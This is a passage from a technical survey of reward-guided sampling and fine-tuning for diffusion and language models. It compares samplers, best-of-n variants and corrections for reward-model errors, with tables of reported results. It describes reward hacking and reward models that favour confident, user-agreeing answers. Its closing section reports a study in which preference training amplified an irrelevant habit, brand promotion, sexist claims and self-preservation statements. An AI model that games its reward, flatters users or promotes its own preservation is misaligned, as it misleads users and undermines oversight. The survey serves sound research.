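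The next table compares the methods at equal numbers of network evaluations. Random starts had twice as many particles for the denoising stage because they used no evaluations on the search. TDS and DAS are two earlier particle methods, and the other rows use TDS after choosing the starting points. Models not used for guidance measured the object counts and the overlap between objects and their requested positions, but the aesthetic score is the reward itself.

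| Starting points | Layout overlap | Average counting error | Exact counts | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, TDS | 0.402 | 5.3 | 27.5% | 6.85 |
| Random, DAS | 0.342 | 4.2 | 15.0% | 6.94 |
| Best of many random draws | 0.427 | 3.7 | 12.5% | 6.88 |
| ULA | 0.374 | 4.8 | 22.5% | 6.87 |
| MALA | 0.401 | 3.6 | 25.0% | 6.91 |
| Ψ-Sampler | 0.471 | 2.9 | 32.5% | 7.01 |

Ψ-Sampler leads in every column, but some of the margins are small. The percentages of exact counts are all multiples of 2.5, which suggests about 40 test images, so the lead over TDS would then be two images. Ψ-Sampler did not come first in any of the three tasks on VQAScore, another measure of how well an image matches its prompt. The evidence for closer sampling is a plot of a two-dimensional toy problem with six modes. MALA underrepresented some of the modes, while Ψ-Sampler matched the target distribution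 more closely.

The starting distribution also relies on the shortcut where it works worst, since predictions from pure noise are normally the blurriest. Yoon and colleagues reply that recent generators, which developers train to follow straighter paths from noise to image, already make clear predictions at the first step, but they list the dependence on these early predictions as a limitation.

### The initial-value bias of fine-tuning

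How much the starting noise should change depends on the sampler. If the noise fully determines the image, the entire tilt toward high-reward images has to come from choosing better noise, but if the image is independent of the starting noise, ordinary noise is already correct. *Adjoint Matching* (Domingo-Enrich, Drozdzal and colleagues, 2024) shows that fine-tuning methods that overlook this difference sample from the wrong distribution.

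The natural objective for fine-tuning is the expected reward minus β times a KL divergence between the new and old denoising paths. The usual version compares paths that begin from the same starting noise x_start and keeps drawing that noise from the same Gaussian. The best possible joint distribution of the starting noise and the finished image x is then

p(x_start, x) · exp(r(x)/β) / V(x_start).

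The target has the constant Z in place of V(x_start). With V(x_start), each starting noise keeps its original probability, however good or bad the images it leads to, and the reward can only redistribute probability among images that share a starting noise. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues call this the initial value function bias. A language model has no starting noise, so the standard RLHF penalty doesn't cause this bias there. Liang and Yu avoid the bias by including the starting noise in their penalty and letting the sampler change the noise's distribution.

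In the two-image example at β = 1, perfect optimisation would give these results:

| Link between starting noise and image | Share of the good image |
|---|---|
| The noise determines the image | 10.0% |
| Half of the starts lead to it 19% of the time, the rest 1% | 49.7% |
| The noise and the image are independent | 69.1% |

In the first row, fine-tuning achieves nothing. *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along* (2026) points out that this is the normal situation for flow matching, because its usual sampler is deterministic.

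Domingo-Enrich and colleagues remove the bias by adding so much noise early in each training run that the final image doesn't depend on the starting noise. For a simple flow-matching model, with time t running from 0 at pure noise to 1 at the finished image, the variance of the added noise per unit of time is 2(1 − t)/t. It is infinite at the start, 2 halfway through and zero at the end. A compensating term in the denoising step keeps the base model's distribution of images unchanged. They call this the memoryless schedule and prove that a model fine-tuned with it can generate images with any amount of added noise, including none, and still follow the target distribution. According to *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, a model trained on another schedule must keep using that schedule to generate images.

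No program can add infinite noise. *Improved techniques for fine-tuning flow models via adjoint matching* (2026) says that implementations have to cap the noise schedule near the start and take smaller steps for accuracy. The cap should leave the output slightly dependent on the starting noise, though far less than a deterministic sampler does.

Adjoint Matching, the training algorithm in the 2024 paper, generates an image, carries the reward's gradient back along the denoising path, and uses it to train the network to change each step. In a one-dimensional test, the memoryless schedule reproduced the target, while constant noise produced visibly biased distributions. The main experiment fine-tuned a text-to-image model on ImageReward and used a different preference model, HPSv2, to evaluate the results. The figures below are for generation without added noise.

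| Model | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 17.9 | 56.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.001 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, β = 0.00008 | 24.5 | 37.2 |
| DRaFT-1 (reward only, early stopping) | 24.4 | 27.4 |

Adjoint Matching kept more variety than DRaFT-1 at about the same preference score. But at β = 0.001, an ImageReward score 0.01 higher makes an image about 22,000 times as likely relative to the base model. The exact target would consist almost entirely of top-scoring images, so the remaining variety suggests that training stopped well short of it. Domingo-Enrich and colleagues show that Adjoint Matching is unbiased in theory and in one dimension, while their image experiment shows a better trade-off between reward and variety.

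*Diffusion Alignment Beyond KL* (Ou, Si and colleagues, 2026) fine-tunes towards a tilted distribution with another loss, the variance of the log importance weights at each denoising step. They prove that this loss is lowest when the step follows its tilted distribution. Like the GFlowNet loss for whole texts, it is zero when all the weights are equal and allows training on outputs from any source. The theorem treats each step separately, with its own reward, so the finished images follow the target only if those step rewards agree with the value function and the starting noise causes no bias.

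One paper trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2 as the reward and compared two versions of its method against GRPO. The versions differ in how they assign a reward to an unfinished image.

| Model | HPSv2 (the reward) | ImageReward | CLIPScore | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.237 | 0.033 | 0.272 | 0.439 |
| GRPO | 0.268 | 0.345 | 0.265 | 0.322 |
| Variance loss, return-to-go reward | 0.272 | 0.343 | 0.271 | 0.367 |
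| Variance loss, difference reward | 0.282 | 0.497 | 0.262 | 0.292 |

The version with the highest reward was a third less diverse than the base model and had the lowest CLIPScore, which measures how well an image matches its prompt. The return-to-go version gained less reward but matched prompts nearly as well as the base model. Ou and colleagues interpret the falling scores as reward hacking, in which training exploits flaws in the reward model. ImageReward scores rose along with HPSv2 scores and so did not reveal the problem, perhaps because both models were trained on human preferences between images and may share some flaws.

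## When the reward model is wrong

All the methods so far rely on the reward model's scores. If they select too strongly for those scores, true quality falls while the scores keep rising, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. Best-of-n is prone to this because drawing more samples always strengthens the selection. That would explain why, in Faria and Smith's tests, the accuracy of best-of-n eventually fell while that of QAlign, which uses a fixed β, kept rising.

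That contrast suggests a general argument for sampling instead of maximising:

1. Reward models make their worst errors on outputs that the base model rarely produces.
2. A fixed β limits how much more often the target distribution produces those outputs.
3. A sampler that converges to the target therefore avoids over-optimisation, however much computation it uses.

### Errors on unfamiliar outputs

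Measuring over-optimisation with human judges is expensive, so in 2022 Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the judges with a large "gold" reward model. They trained a smaller reward model on the gold model's choices, optimised the smaller model's score, and used the gold model's score as the measure of true quality.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same set-up and attribute over-optimisation to a change in the language model's outputs. The reward model learns from pairs of texts that the base model wrote, but training moves the language model towards other texts. In a two-dimensional toy problem, the reward model ranked pairs from the starting distribution well, but its accuracy dropped quickly as training moved the distribution. The true reward first rose and then fell.

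The limited number of comparisons explains part of this. Among 10,000 pairs of base-model answers, an answer with a probability of one in 1,000 appears in about 20 pairs. An answer with a probability of one in 100,000 has an 82% chance of appearing in none of them, in which case its score is a guess based on other answers.

The first premise therefore has some support, but it has to be about rare kinds of text rather than rare individual texts. Every long text is individually rare, and reward models still score most ordinary texts sensibly. The premise does not cover errors on common kinds of text.

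### What a fixed β guarantees

The bound on coverage from the section on rejection sampling, exp(R/β) for rewards that span a range R, also limits how much more common an error can be in the target's outputs than in the base model's. With a range of 6 and β = 1, an error that affects one base output in 10,000 can affect at most about 4% of the target's outputs. With the same range and β = 0.5, the calculated limit is above 100%, so the bound doesn't rule out any error rate.

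*Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar limit for the KL divergence. If rewards lie between 0 and B, the target's divergence from the base model is at most of the order of B/β. This is because the target does at least as well as the base model on the objective J, and its average reward can be at most B higher, so the penalty β · KL cannot exceed B.

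So the second premise holds when β is large compared with the range of the rewards. Developers often choose much smaller values, such as the default of 0.05 that Ackermann and colleagues used, which make the target itself nearly a maximiser.

Converging to a fixed target did not prevent over-optimisation in the experiments in *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026), which tested soft best-of-n on two mathematics benchmarks and a set of multiple-choice questions. Soft best-of-n approaches a target with a fixed β as the number of draws grows. As the draws increased from 1 to 1,024, accuracy typically rose and then fell while the reward model's score kept rising. Ordinary best-of-n showed the same pattern.

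A large β also biases the target towards the base model, which Xiao and colleagues criticise. In an example from Wang, Lin and colleagues, a base model gives a politically slanted answer 90% of the time and a neutral one 10% of the time. The user values the slanted answer at 1 and the neutral one at 2. At β = 1, the target still gives the slanted answer 77% of the time. If the developer instead sets the rewards at 0 for the slanted answer and 3 for the neutral one, the slanted answer's share falls to 31%. Exaggerating the user's preferences helps because the reward model ranks the answers correctly, but it would have amplified the error if the ranking had been wrong.

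### When a less accurate sampler does better

Suppose the base model in the three-answer example also gives a fourth answer, D, with probability 0.001, which lowers A's probability to 0.899. D is a confident fabrication. The reward model gives it a reward of 6, but its true quality is −3. The rewards of A, B and C are correct.

| Sampler | B | C | D | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.0% | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.12 |
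| Exact target, β = 2 | 13.3% | 4.0% | 1.8% | 0.20 |
| Exact target, β = 1 | 14.0% | 11.5% | 23.1% | −0.21 |
| Soft best-of-16, β = 1 | 18.0% | 8.1% | 1.5% | 0.38 |
| Soft best-of-100, β = 1 | 17.0% | 12.4% | 7.2% | 0.33 |
| Best-of-16 | 65.6% | 14.6% | 1.6% | 1.05 |
| Best-of-100 | 33.1% | 57.4% | 9.5% | 1.77 |
| Best-of-1,000 | 0.0% | 36.8% | 63.2% | −0.79 |

At β = 1, an exact sampler does worse than the base model. Soft best-of-16 has the same target but does much better, because it returns one of 16 base draws and so cannot make any output more than 16 times as likely as it is under the base model. This limit reduces D's share from 23.1% to 1.5%, while C's share falls only from 11.5% to 8.1%. Drawing 100 outputs instead of 16 brings it closer to the target and lowers the average quality. Adjusting β does not fix the exact sampler, which achieves its best result of 0.20 at a β of about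 1.75.

Best-of-n does better still until n becomes too large. The true quality of its outputs peaks at about 130 draws, but a developer who sees only the reward model's scores cannot tell where the peak is.

The outcome reverses if the error is small. Suppose the reward model gives D a score of 3.1, just above C. The exact target at β = 1 then produces D only 1.6% of the time and has an average true quality of 0.57, and more computation does not lower that quality. Soft best-of-16 has lower quality in this case, with no benefit in return. Best-of-n behaves as before because it depends only on the ranking, so best-of-1,000 still returns D most of the time.

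The argument for sampling holds when errors in the reward are small compared with β. An undershooting sampler does better when the errors are large and the outputs they affect are rarer than the real improvements. In tests of sequential Monte Carlo on mathematics problems, accuracy also rose with sampling error, though probably for a different reason.

### Heavy-tailed errors

The guarantees for a fixed β require the reward to have an upper limit. Suppose instead that errors have no upper limit and the probability of a score above t falls only as 1/t² for t ≥ 1. This distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential. The average of exp(r/β) is then infinite for every β, so Z is infinite and the target distribution does not exist.

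The KL penalty fails as well. Consider a model that behaves like the base model 99.99% of the time and otherwise samples from the base model's outputs that score above a million. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.0001 · log(10¹²), or 0.0028 nats. Its average score is about 202, compared with 2 for the base model. If the high scores are errors, users gain nothing, since 9,999 answers in 10,000 are no different from the base model's. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso named this failure "catastrophic Goodhart" in 2024, after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise it.

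Real networks give finite scores to texts of limited length, and developers can cap the scores. A cap restores the target distribution, but β has to be large in proportion to the cap. If the cap is 100, one base output in 10,000 receives the capped score. These outputs make up 53% of the target at β = 10 and 89% at β = 5. The objection is therefore strongest for reward models that occasionally make huge errors, and much weaker for those whose scores span only a few units.

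### The dispute over best-of-n

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block et al., 2025) analyses best-of-n with an imperfect reward model and concludes that best-of-n is statistically suboptimal. The paper proposes a pessimistic alternative that replaces the KL penalty with a penalty on the χ² divergence from the base model. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) reaches a conclusion more favourable to best-of-n. The two papers' theorems do not contradict each other because they rest on different assumptions.

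| | Huang and colleagues | Sriraman and Block |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Average true reward | Win rate against the base model |
| Error of the reward model | Mean squared error on base outputs | Share of pairs of base outputs that it misranks |
| Distance between the base model and a better model | χ² divergence | Probability beyond M times the base model's |
| Verdict on best-of-n | Suboptimal, except for yes-or-no rewards | Optimal up to a logarithmic factor if n is well chosen |

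Sriraman and Block compare best-of-n with any better model π\*. Let ε be the share of pairs that the reward model misranks, with half weight for a disagreement about a tie. Let E_M be the part of π\*'s probability that exceeds M times the base model's, added up over all outputs. Apart from constants and logarithms, the win rate of best-of-n falls short of π\*'s by at most

n · ε + Eₙ.

The first term accounts for over-optimisation, since selecting from n draws can multiply the effect of ranking errors by at most n. The second term accounts for good outputs that n draws are unlikely to contain. If π\* always returns C in the original three-answer example, E₁₆ is 0.84 and E₁₀₀ is 0. A second theorem shows that, in the worst case, no method limited to drawing from the base model and scoring the draws can do substantially better.

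They favour win rates because labellers supply comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical true reward. They also object to squared error because it changes when all the rewards are multiplied by ten, even though best-of-n would make the same choices.

Win rate and average true quality differ most when mistakes are rare but severe. In the four-answer example, best-of-16 has a true win rate of 85% against the base model. If D's true quality were −1,000 instead of −3, the win rate would be the same, but the average true quality would drop from 1.05 to −14.8. Sriraman and Block themselves prove that a small share of misranked pairs does not guarantee a small loss of average reward. Win rate is a reasonable standard for comparing the style of chatbot answers. The average is more relevant for harmful outputs, where one failure can outweigh thousands of slight improvements, so Huang and colleagues'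 warning still applies there.

The favourable theorem also needs a very accurate reward model. If the model misranks one pair in ten, n · ε reaches 1 at ten draws, and the bound is then uninformative because a shortfall in win rate can never exceed 1. Sriraman and Block point out that well-tuned best-of-n mostly matched or beat the pessimistic rule in the 2025 paper's own experiments, in quality or in the number of draws. But tuning n requires some measure of true quality.

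To prevent over-optimisation at large n, they propose drawing n outputs, ranking them by reward and returning a random one from the top n/M. As n grows, the procedure approaches the base model's distribution restricted to the top fraction 1/M of outputs by reward. It therefore makes no output more than about M times as likely as under the base model, however large n is. For a fixed M, additional draws only bring the procedure closer to this limit. In the four-answer example with M = 16, the limit is 82.4% B, 16.0% C and 1.6% D, for an average true quality of 1.26. With M = 1,000 it would return only D, so the developer still has to choose M well.

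### Pessimistic and adaptive selection

The pessimistic rule of Huang and colleagues weights outputs by a linear function of the reward instead of an exponential one. In the simplified form that Hsu and colleagues use, the weight is 1 + r/β. For the four answers at β = 1, exact sampling with these weights produces D 0.6% of the time, compared with 23.1% with exponential weights. Even as β approaches zero, D's share never exceeds 4.8%. Adding a constant to every reward changes the linear weights, which is a weakness because comparisons do not determine that constant. Hsu and colleagues first rescale the rewards to lie between 0 and 1.

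Linear weights also favour excellent answers less. Hsu and colleagues argue that the right degree of caution depends on how many of a prompt's outputs score near the maximum. They model the probability that a reward is within u of the maximum as u^(1/κ). If κ is 2, a tenth of outputs score within 0.01 of the maximum, and if κ is 0.25, only one in a hundred million does. They call a large κ a heavy tail, meaning that many outputs score close to a fixed maximum. This is unrelated to the unbounded errors behind catastrophic Goodhart.

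Their analysis compares upper bounds on the loss from each rule. When κ is large, high scores are easy to find, and strong weighting mainly increases the exposure to reward errors. When κ is small, good answers are rare, and linear weighting is too weak to pick them out. Best-of-Tails therefore estimates κ for each prompt from the √n highest of n scores. It then uses the weight

[1 + (α − 1) r/β]^(1/(α − 1)), with α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ₀).

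As α approaches 1, this weight becomes exp(r/β), and at α = 2 it is the linear weight. The constant κ₀ marks the midpoint between the two, and the researchers set it to the median κ over all prompts.

The tests used three language models and four reward models. The linear rule avoided the late fall in accuracy but stopped improving early. Best-of-Tails reached higher accuracy than the linear rule and did not decline at large n. The pattern was similar on general chat prompts, where another reward model measured true quality. The estimate of κ is noisy with fewer than 50 draws. It also uses only the reward model's scores, so it cannot distinguish an easy question with many good answers from one where the reward model overrates many bad answers.

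SLOP, short for sharpened logarithmic opinion pool, checks the scores against known answers. Wang and colleagues, in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, generalise the target to

π(y) ∝ p(y)^α · exp(b · r(y)),

where b corresponds to 1/β. They choose α and b to maximise accuracy on a small calibration set, and b may be negative. In one experiment, a model that answers science questions about images had an accuracy of 63.4% by itself. The researchers paired it with artificial reward models of known accuracy. When the reward model was right less than about 40% of the time, calibration made b negative, because a high score was then evidence against an answer. A method restricted to positive b could only ignore such a reward model.

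The formula extends to several models, each with its own weight. For a mathematics test, the researchers combined four language models and used each model's average log-probability per token as its score. They calibrated the weights on 200 questions with known answers and tested them on the remaining 1,119. The table gives percent accuracy for each model that wrote the candidates, averaged over 20 to 200 candidates. "Top score" means returning the candidate with the highest combined score.

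| Model that writes the candidates | One draw | Best-of-n, best baseline | SLOP, sampled | SLOP, top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7 | 59.4 | 60.1 | 62.8 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1 | 63.2 | 64.2 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6 | 75.5 | 76.1 | 76.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5 | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.3 |

Most of the gain over a single draw comes from having several candidates to choose from. Calibrating the score adds at most 3.4 points over the best baseline, and adds nothing when the strongest model writes the candidates. In all four cases, choosing the candidate with the highest calibrated score beat sampling with that score. So once a developer has corrected the score, sampling has no general advantage for questions with one right answer.

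Combining models helps most when they make different mistakes. Suppose each model's evidence for the right answer over a wrong one is normally distributed, with a mean equal to its standard deviation. One such model picks the right answer 84% of the time, and four independent ones together pick it 98% of the time. If the correlation between any two models is 0.5, four together reach only 90%, and even an unlimited number would reach only 92%.

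### Retraining on the outputs that now matter

Ackermann and colleagues retrain the reward model as the language model changes, without collecting new comparisons, whereas the remedies above leave it unchanged. They reason that a network usually cannot represent human preferences perfectly, so its best fit depends on which outputs the training data emphasise. Even with unlimited comparisons of the base model's answers, the reward model would fit the trained language model's answers badly.

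The correction multiplies the loss for each pair by an importance weight,

w = [q(y₁)/p(y₁)] · [q(y₂)/p(y₂)],

where q is the current model. The labeller's choice does not affect the weight, because people's preference between two given texts is the same whichever model wrote them. If q equals the target in the three-answer example at β = 1, a comparison of A with C gets a weight of 11 and a comparison of A with B gets 1.5, so the reward model learns more from pairs that contain C.

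For long texts these weights vary enormously, so in the language model experiments the researchers raise them to the power 0.001, which turns a weight of one million into 1.014. They retrain the reward model after every 100,000 training samples and then measure the KL penalty from the current model instead of the original base model.

On a summarisation task, summaries from Pythia-1B, a small language model, beat the reference summaries in 62.9% of comparisons after ordinary training, as scored by the gold reward model. The win rate was 71.4% with two rounds of the new method and 73.6% with three.

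| Method (one run each) | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 59.6% |
| Same reward model, new reference for the KL penalty | 67.5% |
| New reference and reweighted reward model, two rounds | 68.6% |
| New reference and reweighted reward model, three rounds | 71.7% |

Changing the reference accounts for 7.9 of the 9.0 points gained in two rounds. It also changes the target. If each round reached its optimum, the second target would be proportional to p(y) exp((r₁(y) + r₂(y))/β), where r₁ and r₂ are the two reward models, so the total reward term roughly doubles. Lowering β in ordinary training also helped, but less than the full method. With nearly equal weights, the reward model is retrained on almost the same data, and some of the remaining benefit may come from averaging two models with different errors.

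*Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) has the same aim but uses domain adaptation, which continually adjusts the reward model to the current outputs during training. In the paper's experiments, this sped up training and raised the true reward.

### Errors on common outputs

Correcting for rare outputs does not help if the reward model misjudges ordinary ones. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a public ranking, and found errors on very common features of answers.

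To test one feature, length, the researchers lengthened correct solutions to mathematics problems from an average of 171 words to 477 and compared them with wrong solutions. An older reward model based on DeBERTa chose the correct solution more often when it was long. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove a preference for length, chose it less often when it was long.

All five models penalised expressions of doubt. When a correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure", accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also preferred the confident version of a wrong answer to the uncertain one.

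The reward models also tended to agree with the user. When a wrong suggestion from the user was added to questions that each model could answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer between 23.7% and 63.3% of the time. Rewards also correlated weakly, at about 0.1 on average, with how closely an answer resembled the style of particular language models.

The argument for sampling does not cover such errors. Suppose half of the base model's answers express doubt, and expressing doubt lowers the reward by 1. An exact sampler reduces the share of these answers to 27% at β = 1 and to 0.005% at β = 0.1. The limit on how far the target can move does not prevent this, because these answers are not rare under the base model.

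Some of the errors are simple to correct. For length, the researchers find the difference between the reward model's average internal states over long and short answers, then remove the component along that direction before the model computes its score. Applying the corrections for length, position and doubt together lowered mean accuracy on a general benchmark only from 70.1% to 69.3%. In best-of-64 selection on mathematics problems, the length correction raised accuracy from 62.1% to 62.8%. The same technique failed for agreement with the user, because it could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without side effects such as less agreement with correct ones.

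### When the model influences its own reward

A reward model can also pick up a bias from the texts that people compare. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) show this in *Alignment Tampering* with a language model they deliberately trained to link quality with an irrelevant habit. When a prompt contained "can you", the model wrote either a good answer that mentioned "AI" or a poor one that did not.

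The researchers drew four answers to each of 5,120 prompts and had GPT-4.1 rank them by helpfulness and harmlessness. The best and worst answers to each prompt formed a training pair. In 41.2% of the pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, and in 0.12% only the rejected one did. Human judges produced a similar imbalance, at 36.1% against 1.3%. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it was not favoring the word itself.

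The labels record which answer is better but not why, so the reward model learned to reward both quality and the habit of mentioning "AI". On new pairs with similar content, it gave the higher score to the answer that mentioned "AI" in 76.9% of cases. Training with PPO or DPO then raised the share of answers that mention AI from 19.4% to 100%. Best-of-16 sampling raised it from 20% to 60%.

An exact sampler would also amplify the habit of mentioning AI. If 20% of the base model's answers mention AI and each scores 2 higher than the rest, such answers make up 65% of the target distribution at β = 1. The base model already writes them often, so a fivefold increase is enough to reach 100%.

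Further experiments separate the possible causes:

- Four outside reward models that preferred answers without "AI" on matched pairs still increased the habit under best-of-n, because the answers that mentioned it were better.
- When the link between quality and the habit was weak, best-of-16 raised its share from 11.0% to 33.2%. When there was hardly any link, the share did not rise.
- Two ordinary language models, trained with a reward model that had learned from the skewed pairs, also picked up the habit. Its share rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other.
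- The effect appeared when only 5% of the comparisons favoured the habit.

The same procedure also amplified promotion of brands, sexist claims and statements in favour of the model's own preservation.

Collecting new comparisons from the trained model only partly solved the problem. After the first round, nearly every answer mentioned AI, so most new pairs had the word in both answers and gave the reward model no information about whether to reward it. By the fifth round, the skewed pairs were a smaller part of the data and the habit grew much less, but quality also improved more slowly. Three reward-modelling techniques designed to resist reward hacking either let the habit spread or limited the gain in quality.

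Hahm and colleagues deliberately built the link between quality and the habit into the model, and they leave open whether ordinary training produces such links. The experiment with outside reward models shows that the link can do damage even when the reward model does not prefer the habit. Preventing this requires changing what the base model writes, because its good answers and the habit occur together in every batch a sampler can choose from.
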